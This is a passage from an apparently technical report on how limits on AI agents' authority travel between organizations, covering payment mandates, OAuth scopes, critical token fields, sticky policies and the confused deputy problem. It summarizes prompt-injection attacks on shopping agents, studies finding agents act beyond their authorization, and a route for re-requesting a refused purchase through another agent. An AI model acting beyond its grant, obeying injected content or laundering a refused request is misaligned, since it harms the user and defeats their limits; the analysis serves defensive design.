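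The card networks' schemes are already in use. David Birch reports that Visa announced live agent transactions across Europe in July 2026 with more than 30 card issuers and merchants, including the travel company lastminute.com. Mastercard says all its European issuers can now use Agent Pay. In November, Visa announced plans to extend its European readiness program to merchants and payment companies, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Visa erweitert Agentic-Ready-Programm auf Acquirer und Zahlungsdienstleister* (2026). By contrast, Aviv and colleagues could not find a complete public deployment of AP2 to test for their August 2026 paper, so they built one.

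When a merchant, a bank and a card network handle the same purchase, they do not routinely tell each other what the customer allowed an agent to do. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, is planning a framework to give them that information, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). McConvey (2026) reported that Visa, Mastercard and Ant International were also working in September to make their agent protocols interoperable.

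### What security researchers have found

Aviv and colleagues identified 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rated eight of them as high. They demonstrated attacks covering all eight, along with defenses, on their test system. They assumed that developers would implement AP2's cryptography correctly, so their attacks work around the signatures without forging them.

In one of the eight, an attacker manipulates the listings, tool results or messages that an agent reads before anyone signs the purchase. If Dana has left, a false listing could steer Alder's agent to a 1,190-euro fare with two connections when a direct flight costs 800. Every signature would be valid and the price would be within her limit. The limit caps the loss from that purchase, but it doesn't protect preferences that the mandate leaves out, such as a direct flight.

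The researchers' ratings average a standard severity score with a score for how much an agent's behavior could worsen the attack. They then multiply the average by 0.97, because they had demonstrated the attacks in tests but not observed them in real deployments. For manipulated context, the result is

$$\frac{8.3 + 6.5}{2} \times 0.97 \approx 7.2$$

on a scale where "high" starts at 7.0. The score assumes that nobody has added defenses, so a real deployment could be at lower risk. Reusing a mandate scored 6.3 with a single agent and 6.7 with several agents, which could all use the same mandate at once.

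Aviv and colleagues summarize two earlier studies of attacks on AP2 version 0.1. Debi and colleagues planted malicious content that changed how a shopping agent ranked products and made it leak user data. Lan and colleagues found flaws that allowed mandates to be reused without detection. Version 0.2 added defenses against reuse, but it cannot protect the information an agent reads before drafting a mandate, because nobody has signed that information as part of Dana's authorization.

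### Why payments suit mandates, and what a claim would need

Spending is unusually easy to limit. Software can compare 135000 with 120000 without any information about air travel, and every company involved will get the same answer. Card payments also pass through a wallet service or bank that can refuse to release the funds, so enforcement does not depend on the seller alone. Card networks also have rules for disputed payments. AP2's signed mandates and receipts are designed to serve as evidence in such cases, although the protocol leaves the dispute procedure to others.

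Suppose the airline loses Dana's bag, and she tells Alder's agent to "handle my claim" with her travel insurer. A mandate could set a minimum settlement of 400 euros. AP2 allows new types of mandate and constraint for other uses, but for each constraint someone must write a rule that ordinary software can evaluate. "Don't admit fault" and "share only the medical details they need" have no obvious rule of that kind, because checking them requires judging what a statement means.

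A claim also has no single final offer for Dana to approve. The agent may describe the bag, answer questions, upload receipts and negotiate over several weeks, and any of these steps could affect the outcome. Asking her to sign each one would defeat the purpose of delegating, while a broad permission would leave most decisions to the agent.

There is also no equivalent of the wallet service. The agent sends documents straight to the insurer, so no independent company can stop a message that exceeds Dana's instructions. And while a bank can return a mistaken payment, nobody can undo the disclosure of a medical record that the agent should not have sent.

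## Translating permissions between organizations

A payment mandate can express Dana's price limit because 1,200 euros means the same thing to every company involved. Most permissions have no such common unit. Before Birch can honor a permission that Alder granted, somebody has to find the closest permission in Birch's system, and it may allow far more or far less than Dana meant.

### What a scope name leaves out

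Each service defines its own scopes, so the same name can mean different things at two companies. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2026), an IETF draft of OAuth's next version, makes exceptions only for scopes that an extension defines, such as OpenID Connect's scopes for a user's profile data. If `trips.read` covered one employee's itineraries at Alder and those of a whole corporate account at Birch, software that compared the two strings would find no difference.

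Scopes are also coarse inside the service that defines them. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope can permit an agent to call "transfer" but cannot limit it to transferring $100 to Bob. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a scope such as `files.read` does not specify the purpose of the task, which documents are relevant, who may receive them, how many calls are allowed, or that access expires when the task is done.

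### Excess and lost grants

Suppose Dana asks Alder's agent to look up the arrival time of a trip she has booked through Birch, and gives it permission to read only that trip. Birch offers outside agents only one scope, `bookings:manage`, which lets them read, change, cancel and share any trip in the account. Dana's account contains 30 trips, so a token with that scope permits 4 × 30 = 120 combinations of action and trip, although she agreed to only one.

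The mismatch can be measured by treating a permission as a set of pairs, each consisting of an action and an object. If *G* is the set Dana granted and *T* is the set the translated permission allows, then

$$\text{excess grant} = T \setminus G, \qquad \text{lost grant} = G \setminus T$$

where the backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". Here the excess grant contains 119 pairs and the lost grant is empty. Other translations err in the opposite direction, or in both:

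| Dana grants | Birch's closest permission | Pairs allowed | Excess | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one trip | Manage all 30 trips | 120 | 119 | 0 |
| Read and change one trip | Read all 30 trips | 30 | 29 | 1 |
| Read one trip | None, so Birch refuses | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Read one trip | Read one named trip | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These counts do not measure harm. One excess pair that lets an agent cancel tomorrow's flight may do more harm than 29 that reveal old itineraries.

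When a translation drops a permission that an agent needs, the job stops and somebody complains. An extra permission doesn't stop the job, so nobody may notice it until the agent makes a mistake or an attacker takes control of it. Administrators who hear only about the stopped jobs have a reason to choose broader permissions.

Other safeguards depend on the translation too. Diaconu and colleagues propose limiting an agent to the intersection of four sets of permissions. If software intersects the strings `trips.read` and `bookings:manage`, the result is empty and Dana's agent gets no permissions, but if an administrator has recorded the two as equivalent, all 120 pairs remain.

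### Claims transcription

In OAuth identity chaining, both servers may add, remove or change claims, which Schwenkschuster and colleagues call *claims transcription*. They may do this to translate Dana's identifier or to withhold details Birch doesn't need. The agent can also ask for fewer permissions than Dana's token contains.

Schwenkschuster and colleagues write that authorization servers "need to verify" that the requested scopes carry no more privilege than those of the subject token, but they do not use the capitalized "MUST" that marks their draft's formal requirements. In their example, a developer needs only read access in another domain, so the home server removes "write" and "admin" from the grant.

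The check compares the request with the subject token, which Alder's server receives and Birch's server does not. Dana's lookup could therefore go like this:

1. Dana's token contains Alder's scope `trips.read`. The agent asks for a grant with the same scope, and Alder's server finds no increase in privilege.
2. Birch's server receives the grant. It has no scope named `trips.read`, so its settings substitute `bookings:manage`.
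3. Birch's server issues the access token and, as OAuth requires when the scope has changed, tells the agent which scope it granted.

Alder's check was correct, but the 119 extra pairs appeared afterward. The agent learns the new scope's name but not what the scope covers. The draft leaves the format of transcribed claims undefined. It calls for the side that writes a claim and the side that interprets it to agree on the claim's meaning and keep their access controls consistent, but leaves the two companies to work out how.

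### Structured authorization details

One way to avoid the mismatch is to describe the permission instead of naming it. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a parameter for this called `authorization_details`. If Birch supported a suitable type, Alder's agent could request exactly what Dana granted:

```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "https://birch.example/trip",
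      "actions": ["read"],
      "identifier": "trip-17"
    }
  ]
}
```

The `type` field determines which other fields the object may contain. The standard provides common fields for actions, kinds of data, locations, levels of privilege and a specific resource, but each service decides which values it accepts.

A carelessly written request can still give an agent more access than intended, because an object permits every combination of the values it lists. Suppose Dana wants the agent to read her itineraries and upload receipts. One object that lists the actions `read` and `write` and the data types `itineraries` and `receipts` permits four combinations, including writing to her itineraries. Two separate objects, one for reading itineraries and one for writing receipts, permit only what she wants.

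A server must refuse a request whose authorization details contain an unknown type or field. With ordinary scopes, it may ignore all or part of the request and grant different permissions. A misunderstanding about authorization details is therefore more likely to cause a visible refusal than to grant too much access unnoticed.

The server can also let Dana do the translation. Alder's agent could ask to read a trip without saying which. Birch's server could then show Dana her 30 trips, let her pick one and add its identifier to the permission. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe this approach for bank accounts and medical records. Dana chooses from Birch's own records, so nobody has to guess which trip she meant, but she has to be available and able to sign in at Birch.

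Attenuation is harder because it requires telling whether one permission is narrower than another. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that no standard method can compare two arbitrary requests. For example, `write` may include reading at one service but not at another. Alder's server would need Birch's rules to decide whether a request goes beyond what Dana allowed.

Alder's agent also has to know how to write the request. A server can publish the names of the types it supports, but the standard provides no way to describe them. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) observes that clients rely on separate agreements instead, and proposes descriptions that clients can fetch automatically.

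*Beyond OAuth* also objects that if every permission names exact values, each call needs its own permission, and the user ends up confirming every step. Structured details also cannot express a condition that depends on another company's answer. For example, Dana could not use them to let the agent cancel her hotel at Birch only if Cedar has canceled the flight.

### Shared vocabularies and mapping tables

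Alder and Birch would have nothing to translate if they used the same terms with the same meanings. *AuthZEN RAR Profile* (2024) moves toward this by giving authorization details a stricter structure, with separate parts for the user and the resource. This makes requests from different companies easier to process, but Alder and Birch still have to agree on what counts as a trip and what "manage" includes.

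The profile that Diaconu and colleagues propose for agent credentials has a similar limit. It requires claims for the agent's identifier, its type, its scopes and the domain that issued the credential, but leaves each receiving domain to map the scopes to its own permissions. Even the draft's sample credential lists "authorized capabilities" instead of scopes and omits the claim for the issuing domain, so a server that followed the profile would have to reject it. A shared vocabulary needs an organization to maintain it and members willing to follow it, as universities have in their federations.

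If Alder and Birch have no shared vocabulary, they can write a *mapping table* that pairs each of Alder's permissions with one of Birch's, much as certificate authorities map one another's policies. Diaconu and colleagues say servers must not assume that a claim means the same thing in two domains, and recommend checking for an explicit mapping before accepting a credential. A table can be precise, because people who know both systems can examine each row. But ten companies that all deal with one another need 90 one-way tables. With a shared vocabulary they need only 20, because each company needs one table to translate its permissions into the vocabulary and one to translate back.

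Tables also go out of date. If Birch adds a fifth action to `bookings:manage`, the permission grows from 120 pairs to 150, although the table has not changed. Diaconu and colleagues list *claim semantic drift*, meaning differing interpretations of the same claim, as a security threat.

### Policy languages

A *policy language* lets administrators write access rules that software can evaluate. Birch could use one to narrow its broad scope. In Rego, a widely used policy language, the rule for Dana's request might be:

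```rego
allow if {
  input.action == "read"
  input.trip_id == "trip-17"
}
```

If Birch's software checks both the token and this rule, only one of the 120 pairs gets through.

Sending such a rule from Alder to Birch would bring back the translation problem, because the rule works only if both companies use the same field names. If Birch's software uses `operation` instead of `action`, the rule never matches and Dana loses her permission. A rule that blocks requests whose `action` is "cancel" would also never match, so Birch would let the cancellation through.

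Once two policies use the same language and field names, software can compare them exactly. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) does this for Amazon Web Services policies by converting each into a logical formula and testing whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, one policy allows a request that the other denies, which means the translation has added a permission or lost one.

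### Translation by a language model

A language model could write the mapping or turn Dana's words into permissions. South suggests that a user approve an instruction such as "Book my travel for the upcoming conference". AI then helps translate it into precise permissions that ordinary software enforces. *Beyond OAuth* similarly limits the model to one translation at the start, in a restricted format, and leaves all later checks to software with predictable results. These designs keep an agent from changing its permissions during a job. But if Dana approves only the instruction and the model mistranslates it, the software will enforce the wrong permissions.

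*Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) tested how well models turn requests to a company's help desk into structured policy changes. Accuracy ranged from 24.2 to 96.9 percent depending on the model. Even at the highest accuracy, a company that processed 1,000 requests would get about 31 wrong policies. Accuracy fell as the wording became more abstract, although several models were nearly perfect on requests that required no further context. The proprietary models in the test were from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, released in 2025, so current models may do better.

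Such a score treats adding a permission that should not exist and losing one that should as equally wrong. It can also penalize a correct policy for being written differently from the expected answer. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) addresses this second problem by judging whether each rule has the same meaning as its source sentence. The researchers graded the results for 714 sentences without knowing which method had produced them.

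Their own method includes a safeguard called *back-translation*. Software turns each extracted rule back into an English sentence, a separate model call compares that sentence with the source, and a person reviews any rule that looks wrong. In Dana's case, a back-translation of `bookings:manage` might read "may read, change, cancel and share all your trips", and she could refuse. The software would need Birch's definition of the scope to produce that sentence.

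A model may also fail to produce any rule for a requirement. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), which translates 372 access statements into Rego, warns that asking a model directly can leave complex or ambiguous requirements unimplemented. A missing permission blocks access that should be allowed, and a missing exception to a broader permission allows access that should be blocked. To avoid this, the paper divides the translation into stages with checks between them.

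All of these studies start with English or with one system's policies. Translating Alder's scopes into Birch's would also require accurate definitions from both companies, so the measured rates are only a rough guide to that task.

Agents can exceed their authority even without a separate translation step. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested 24 combinations of models and agent software, and the agents acted outside their authorization in 19.2 percent of cases. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for a setup using GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 percent for one using GLM 5.3. The rate was 14.0 percent when agents consulted the person they were working for before finishing, and 21.6 percent when they did not. Although the study did not measure translation accuracy, its results support South's proposal to let ordinary software enforce the limits.

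### When two harmless mappings form a loop

Accurate mappings can still be unsafe in combination. Suppose Alder's travel assistants draft trip requests and its travel managers approve them. Alder and Birch add two mappings between their roles:

1. Alder's travel assistants may act as client coordinators at Birch, so that they can correct bookings.
2. Birch's client coordinators may act as travel managers at Alder, so that they can approve a new flight when a cancellation strands someone at night.

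The first mapping alone gives an assistant no new power at Alder, and the second alone gives Alder's own staff nothing. With both, an assistant can become a coordinator at Birch, return to Alder as a manager and approve a trip that the same assistant drafted.

Gong and Qian studied this problem in the 1990s in *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation* and set out two principles. The *principle of autonomy* requires that any access a system permitted before joining the others remain permitted, and the *principle of security* requires that any access it denied remain denied. Access between systems is new, and Gong and Qian allow it unless somebody explicitly forbids it.

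They represent users and their files as points in a graph, with an arrow from *u* to *v* if *u* has access to *v*. Following several arrows in a row gives indirect access. Let $A_i^+$ be all the direct and indirect access inside organization *i*, and $B^+$ all the access in the combined system. The two principles hold if, for every *u* and *v* inside the same organization,

$$(u,v) \in B^+ \iff (u,v) \in A_i^+$$

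The loop breaks this condition because the pair (assistant, manager) is in $B^+$ but not in Alder's own set.

Software can check a proposed set of cross-links fairly quickly by finding all the indirect paths and comparing them with each organization's original rules. The time this takes grows at most with the cube of the number of points. Deciding which links to remove is much harder. Gong and Qian proved that finding the largest safe set is *NP-complete*, meaning that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size. They showed that a fast solution would also solve the known hard problem of breaking every loop in a graph by removing as few arrows as possible.

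A simple shortcut is to add the links one at a time, keeping each one that causes no violation. The result is safe, but one early link may rule out two later ones that would have been more useful. Gong and Qian also showed that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within a fixed number of links of the best one. Their proofs use very simple access rules. For a more general setting, *Computational issues in secure interoperation* (Gong and Qian, 1996) reports that the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

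Safety is easier to check when the connections between organizations form a chain, a star or any other tree, because the whole network is then safe if each connected pair is safe. Alder, Birch and Cedar form a chain, so Alder and Birch can check their links without involving Cedar. If Alder later connects directly to Cedar, the three form a ring, and somebody has to check all their links together.

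Satisfying both principles does not prevent the excess grant in Dana's lookup, because the principle of security protects only restrictions inside one organization and all 119 extra pairs cross from Alder's agent to Birch's bookings. Somebody would have to list those pairs as forbidden to block them.

### Role mapping in practice

*Secure Interoperation in a Multidomain Environment Employing RBAC Policies* (Shafiq, Joshi and colleagues, 2005) applies the two principles to *role-based access control*, in which people get permissions through their jobs. In one example, a junior tax collection clerk in a county treasurer's office gains a more senior clerk's permissions through a role in the county clerk's office.

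They also covered *separation of duty*, a rule that stops one person from holding two conflicting roles. The treasurer's office does not let the same person assess taxes and send the bills. But its tax collection manager could work as a billing clerk and gain the assessment clerk's permissions through the other office. Checking only for loops in the role hierarchy can miss this kind of violation.

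Shafiq and colleagues chose which mappings to remove by using *integer programming*, a method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices under a set of constraints. For three county offices, the software created almost 1,500 constraints. It removed five mappings and kept 102 cases of access across offices, the most that the security rules allowed. Administrators can give important access more weight so that the software is more likely to keep it.

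The method can also relax the principle of autonomy by letting an office accept new restrictions on its own staff, up to a limit it sets, in return for more sharing. Shafiq and colleagues suggest that government agencies might prefer more sharing, while health-care organizations might prefer more autonomy. Shafiq and colleagues do not offer the same choice about security.

The method does not cover differences in meaning, which are left to other research, so it cannot detect that a mapping translates "read" as "manage". Its computing time grows exponentially in the worst case, and administrators have to repeat the calculation whenever an organization joins, leaves or changes its rules. AI agents that find new partners during a job could change the set of links many times a day.

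## Whether the receiving organization must honor upstream restrictions

Even an accurately translated limit protects Dana only if Cedar acts on it. Cedar's software may never receive the limit, or may ignore it. Cedar may also object that it never agreed to follow instructions from another company's employee.

### When Cedar could apply each limit

*Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness* (Akaichi and Kirrane, 2022) surveys *usage control*, which concerns what recipients do with data after they get access. One definition in the survey separates *provisions*, which someone must satisfy before getting access, from *obligations*, which they must fulfill afterward. For example, an obligation might require a marketing company that downloads people's electricity data to delete it within 10 days.

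Before a sale, Cedar can check Dana's price ceiling by comparing two numbers. It can also check "refundable only", but only if Cedar and Dana mean the same thing by "refundable". Cedar might call a fare refundable if it refunds it with a voucher, while Dana expects cash.

The limit on her passport number, by contrast, allows Cedar to have the number, because Cedar is the airline. It affects Cedar only afterward, when Cedar might pass the number to a hotel partner. Cedar may also be unable to comply fully, because many countries require airlines to send passport details to border authorities.

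### What makes a limit binding on software

A limit binds Cedar's software only if the credential contains it and nobody along the way can remove it unnoticed. The software must also be able to interpret the limit, and must reject the request if it can't.

Cedar won't receive Dana's price ceiling in a credential if Alder's agent writes it only in the text of an A2A message, or if Birch's server omits it from the grant it issues for Cedar. McGuinness, in *Delegated Authority*, lists audience restrictions on tokens as one reason detailed authorization requests are limited in how far they can carry a task's limits. Even if the ceiling arrives under Alder's signature, Cedar's software may have no code to handle it. The result then depends on the format's rule for unrecognized content.

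### Rules for content the recipient does not understand

*JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, 2015) requires recipients to ignore claims they do not understand, unless the application using the tokens sets a stricter rule. This lets issuers add new claims without breaking older software, but it also lets Cedar's software ignore Alder's invented `max_price` claim. A few standard claims, such as `aud`, can force a recipient to reject the token. Airlines could agree to treat `max_price` just as strictly, but the agreement would cover only those that joined.

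The signature format underneath these tokens has a stricter device. A signed token begins with a header, which can contain a list named `crit`, for "critical". Under the rules in Jones (2015), in *JSON Web Signature (JWS)*, the token is invalid if the recipient does not understand and support every item on that list. Alder's header might look like this:

```json
{
  "alg": "ES256",
  "crit": ["https://alder.example/max-price"],
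  "https://alder.example/max-price": { "currency": "EUR", "max": 120000 }
}
```

The list must be in the signed part of the header, so Birch cannot delete it without invalidating Alder's signature. However, the list can name only header fields. Alder cannot mark a claim in the body of the token as critical, so it has to put the limit, or a reference to it, in the header.

X.509, the standard format for certificates that tie a public key to a name, has a similar rule. A certificate can contain extra fields called *extensions*, each marked critical or non-critical. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) requires software to reject a certificate if it does not recognize a critical extension or cannot process its contents. Software may ignore a non-critical extension it does not recognize but must process one it does, so a recipient that can read a limit can't choose to skip it.

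| Where the limit is | If the recipient does not understand it | If the recipient understands it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token claim | Ignores it, unless the application has a stricter rule | Follows the rules for that claim, if there are any |
| Token header field listed in `crit` | Rejects the token | Processes it |
| Critical certificate extension | Rejects the certificate | Processes it |
| Non-critical certificate extension | May ignore it | Processes it |

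Cooper cautions that critical extensions may prevent systems from working together. If Alder marked Dana's preference for an aisle seat as critical, every airline whose software can't process that field would refuse her booking. Alder would do better to mark only those limits as critical where having no ticket is better than having the wrong one.

Software does not always follow these rules. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyJWT accepts unknown `crit` header extensions* (2026) describes a flaw in PyJWT, a Python library for tokens. In the demonstration, a token's header listed an unfamiliar critical field with the value "require-mfa", meaning that the user must log in with more than one proof of identity. PyJWT accepted the token anyway. Another library, jwcrypto, rejects such tokens, so if a company used jwcrypto at its gateway and PyJWT behind it, the gateway would reject a token that PyJWT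 would accept. The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 and compares it to an earlier flaw in the library Authlib. PyJWT 2.12.0 fixes the problem, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-32597* (2026).

A developer can also satisfy the rule without enforcing the limit. Documentation in Debian's software archive describes a library setting that marks a critical field as recognized. The setting stops the error message, but the library does not process the field, so the developer still has to write the check. Someone at Cedar could add `max-price` to the recognized fields without comparing any prices, and Alder could not tell.

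Recipients may also understand only part of a limit. In a message titled *Lack of clarity in X.509* (2008), a member of the x500standard mailing list reported that browsers had handled critical extensions differently in a colleague's tests. The writer asked whether software that understands only part of an extension should ignore the rest or reject the whole certificate. Cedar would face the same choice if it recognized a field for refundability but not the value "cash only".

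### Limits that exist only as sentences

Much of what Dana wants may not fit into a structured field. Instructions such as "keep it reasonable" and "nothing too early" can reach Cedar only as text, which its agent's language model may well follow. But no signature connects that text to Dana, so an attacker could add a sentence claiming that she has since agreed to a higher price.

AGNTCY treats a goal written in prose as context for a person deciding whether to approve an action. Cedar's agent could similarly treat written limits as a reason to pause and ask, but never as permission to do more. A forged sentence could then delay a booking but could not authorize a more expensive one.

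Another way to avoid the problem is to restrict what users can express. *Sticky Policies* (Pearson and Casassa Mont, 2011) describes a design for protecting personal data in which organizations publish a list of the policies they support. Users choose from the list and adjust details such as a deletion date. Software can interpret every choice, but Dana cannot set a limit the organization has not thought of or does not want to offer.

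### Conditions attached to data

A *sticky policy* is a set of conditions that travels with a piece of data. Pearson and Casassa Mont, who worked at HP Labs, attach the conditions by encrypting the data and giving control of the key to a *trust authority*, an independent service that the user has chosen. One of their examples is a travel agency that shares customer data with hotels and car rental companies. For Dana's passport number, the process would go like this:

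1. Dana's software writes a policy, such as "airlines only, delete 30 days after the flight". It encrypts the number with a new random key *K*.
2. It joins *K* to a hash of the policy, encrypts the pair so that only the trust authority can read it, and signs the result.
3. Birch receives the whole package and forwards it to Cedar. Birch cannot read the number, because it does not have *K*.
4. Cedar sends the policy and the encrypted key to the trust authority. The authority checks whether Cedar meets the conditions and may require a signed promise to follow them.
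5. If the checks succeed, the authority encrypts *K* for Cedar, which decrypts the number. The authority keeps a record of the promise.

In symbols, the package contains the policy and

$$E_{TA}(K \,\|\, h(\text{policy})), \quad \text{Sig}_{Dana}\big(E_{TA}(K \,\|\, h(\text{policy}))\big), \quad E_K(\text{passport number})$$

where $E_{TA}$ means encryption for the trust authority, $h$ is the hash and $\|$ joins two pieces of data. If anyone changes the policy, its hash no longer matches the one stored with the key.

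With this design, Alder doesn't need to know in advance which airline Birch will choose, as it would if it encrypted the number directly for Cedar. The design can also split the key among several authorities so that no single one can release it.

The protection ends when Cedar decrypts the number. Pearson and Casassa Mont acknowledge that the recipient then has the data in full and can break its promise. They considered protection that continues after decryption, but found that the available options either scaled poorly or made unrealistic demands on the recipient's hardware or operating system.

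The trust authority therefore needs either a cooperative recipient or *attestation*, technical evidence of what software the recipient's machine is running. Attestation could show that Cedar's booking system contains a deletion routine, but an employee could still copy the number off a screen.

*Policy Patterns for Usage Control in Data Spaces* (2023) describes *detective* mechanisms, such as logs, audits and notices to users, for cases where prevention is impossible. These can provide evidence of misuse, but only after it has happened. *CamFlow* (2015) says that sticky policies tend to be complex and heavyweight, so systems usually enforce them only at certain points, such as the boundary between two organizations. Dana is mostly concerned about what happens after the number crosses that boundary.

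Trials have done little to settle whether recipients comply. EnCoRe, a British research project, built the core mechanisms for sticky policies, but Pearson and Casassa Mont listed a case study with a customer as a next step. The project planned studies of personnel management, biobanks and assisted living, according to *EnCoRe*. A later pilot, described in Internet Safety Labs' *Spotlight Report 6 IEEE P7012 Pilot Project Report* (2022), built a prototype agent that let people send their own legally binding privacy terms to one small business. Its questions to individuals measured demand rather than compliance, covering whether they wanted to send such terms and have a dashboard for managing the data they shared.

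Enforcement is easier when everyone uses the same platform, but Alder and Cedar do not share one. *Developing an Operational Model for an Internet of Data Based Trusted Data* (2026) proposes such a platform for vocational education, in which software checks each request against the data provider's policy and logs the result.

### Requiring a person's approval

Reece's tenth requirement, R10, applies the "must understand" approach to rules that require a person's approval when an agent is about to take certain actions, such as making a payment above a threshold, exporting data or acting in the physical world. A shared authorization server can enforce such a rule within one company, but across companies every handoff has to include the rule, or the last agent will not receive the instruction to get approval.

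Suppose Dana allows nonrefundable fares after all, but only if she approves each one. Under R10, a purchase would go like this:

1. Alder's server writes the approval rule into the grant. Birch may tighten it, for instance by requiring her approval for every ticket, but cannot remove it.
2. Birch's agent finds a nonrefundable seat for 1,150 euros, and Dana approves it. The evidence of her approval identifies the flight, the price and Dana herself.
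3. Cedar checks that the evidence matches the request, without having to contact Alder, and sells one ticket. If Cedar's software does not recognize the approval rule, it must refuse.
4. If Birch's agent presents the same approval again, Cedar refuses, even though the signature is still valid.

A refusal must not use up the approval. Otherwise an attacker could keep presenting Dana's approval with a slightly wrong price, forcing her to approve the purchase again each time. Reece points out that the logs would record only correct refusals of bad requests. If the connection is lost and Cedar may already have sold the ticket, it has to find out what happened to the first attempt before anyone tries again.

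The evidence can prove what text the system committed to showing Dana, but not that she understood it. If the agent holds Dana's login credentials, no evidence can prove that she, rather than the agent, gave the approval.

*EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, explains that existing credentials do not fill this role because they do not show that a person authorized an action. Transaction tokens identify programs, and attestation verifies a machine or program. The draft belongs to the EMILIA Protocol, one of two outside implementations whose developers reported their progress on R10 in the summer of 2026. According to Schrock, who reported on EMILIA, its receipts let a recipient confirm offline that an authorized person approved one specific action exactly once. But EMILIA only partly meets the condition that the delegation include the approval rule, because its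 current mapping to OAuth and related formats omits it.

The other implementation, Arun Thallapelly's OASNT, ties each approval to three hashes or fingerprints, which cover the action with its details, the exact content displayed to the approver, and the specific request. OASNT keeps the approval rule in the receiving organization's policy rather than in the delegation. If Cedar used OASNT, it could require approval for all nonrefundable fares, but it would not learn that Dana had asked for this herself.

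Two implementations with different designs stopped at the same condition, so Reece infers that existing formats are the obstacle. EMILIA's report supports this inference, but OASNT's is weaker evidence because Thallapelly did not attempt the step. Reece also maintains an implementation that exercises all ten requirements, but has left the details for later documents.

Schrock has proposed a token claim, `human_authorization_ref`, that points to a person's approval. This would help Cedar find an existing approval. But if Birch's agent left out the claim, Cedar would need the original rule to know that the claim was missing.

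### What Cedar owes Dana

On one view, Cedar has to follow only its own policies and agreements. It cannot keep track of the terms that thousands of employers might attach to their tokens. If a signed claim could bind anyone who received it, Alder could require Cedar to hold seats for a week at no charge. Birch accepted the job and chose the fare, so Birch should be responsible for any mistakes. Current practice largely fits this view, since A2A and OASNT both leave authorization rules to the receiving side.

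The opposing view starts from what Dana authorized, which was a refundable ticket for up to 1,200 euros. Nobody has her authority to buy a nonrefundable one for 1,450. If Cedar knows this and sells the ticket on her behalf anyway, it exceeds her authorization. Cedar can always refuse the booking, so it does not have to do anything for Alder. Alder's demand for free seat holds would therefore fail on this view too, because a seat hold is a service, not a limit on what Dana authorized. Likewise, under the rules for critical fields, a recipient may reject a credential but may not accept it and ignore its conditions.

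Much of the disagreement depends on whose authority Cedar is using. If Cedar charges Dana's card or cancels her existing flight, it needs her permission, and her limits are part of that permission. If it sells a seat to Birch on Birch's account, it can rely on Birch's standing authority and needs nothing from Dana.

The difficult case is a sale on Birch's account when the request also contains Dana's limits. Cedar does not need Dana's grant to make the sale, but it has been told that the ticket would violate her limits. If the limits bind Cedar only when it reads them, it has a reason not to read them. A "must understand" rule prevents Cedar from ignoring the limits in credentials it chooses to accept, although Cedar could still ask Birch to send requests without those credentials. Whether knowing about a limit changes Cedar's legal position depends on contract and agency law.

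Dana's passport number needs a different solution, because Cedar is entitled to have it and a refusal at booking cannot control what Cedar does later. Cedar has to promise how it will handle the number in the future. With a sticky policy, the trust authority can demand that promise before it releases the key, and *CamFlow* suggests that the promise may help form a contract between the data's owner and the service. Cedar would then be bound by its own agreement, which is a reason to comply even on the view most favorable to Cedar.

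## Gaining authority by routing a request through another organization's agent

Even if Cedar enforces Dana's limits whenever it receives them, Birch can buy tickets under its own standing authority, which her limits do not restrict. An agent that Cedar has refused may therefore get the tickets by asking Birch. This is a form of the confused deputy problem, which is much older than AI agents.

### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

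The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy's 1988 essay about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also saved usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write to files there. The same directory contained Tymshare's billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging notes. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the notes replaced the billing records.

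Hardy traces the failure to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer's permissions and its own, with no way to specify which it was using for a particular file. Blocking the billing file by name would not have been enough, because the directory contained other sensitive files and some people had good reason to write to it.

Tymshare's first remedy was a command that let a program choose one of its two authorities before opening a file. Some programs soon needed more than two, and not all permissions were for files. Hardy came to prefer *capabilities*, references that identify an object and give permission to use it. Under that design, a customer gives the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of typing its name. A customer without access to the billing file has no capability for that file and so can't give one to the compiler.

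### How a refused request succeeds through Birch

Suppose Cedar also accepts requests directly from travelers' agents, as long as they present a signed grant. Alder's agent could then get around a refusal like this:

1. Alder's agent asks Cedar for the nonrefundable 1,450-euro seat and presents Dana's grant.
2. Cedar compares the request with the grant and refuses, because the fare is too expensive and nonrefundable.
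3. Alder's agent asks Birch's agent for the same seat without mentioning the refusal or Dana's limits.
4. Birch's agent requests the seat using Birch's own credential.
5. Cedar finds that 1,450 euros is within Birch's 10,000-euro limit and sells the ticket.

Cedar first refused and then approved the same purchase for the same traveler. It checked both credentials correctly, but the second contained nothing about what Dana allowed.

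*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a formal condition for a confused deputy. If *R* is the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource, the problem occurs when an agent uses a resource for a user and

$$(\text{user}, \text{resource}) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (\text{agent}, \text{resource}) \in R$$

In the paper's example, an employee who isn't allowed to open the personnel database asks an agent to list everyone's salary, and the agent does so using its administrator's access. The condition that an agent uses access the requester lacks describes the problem well inside one company, but between companies it also fits ordinary business. Dana uses Birch, a travel agency, because Birch has access to Cedar's ticketing system and Dana does not.

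### What counts as authority laundering

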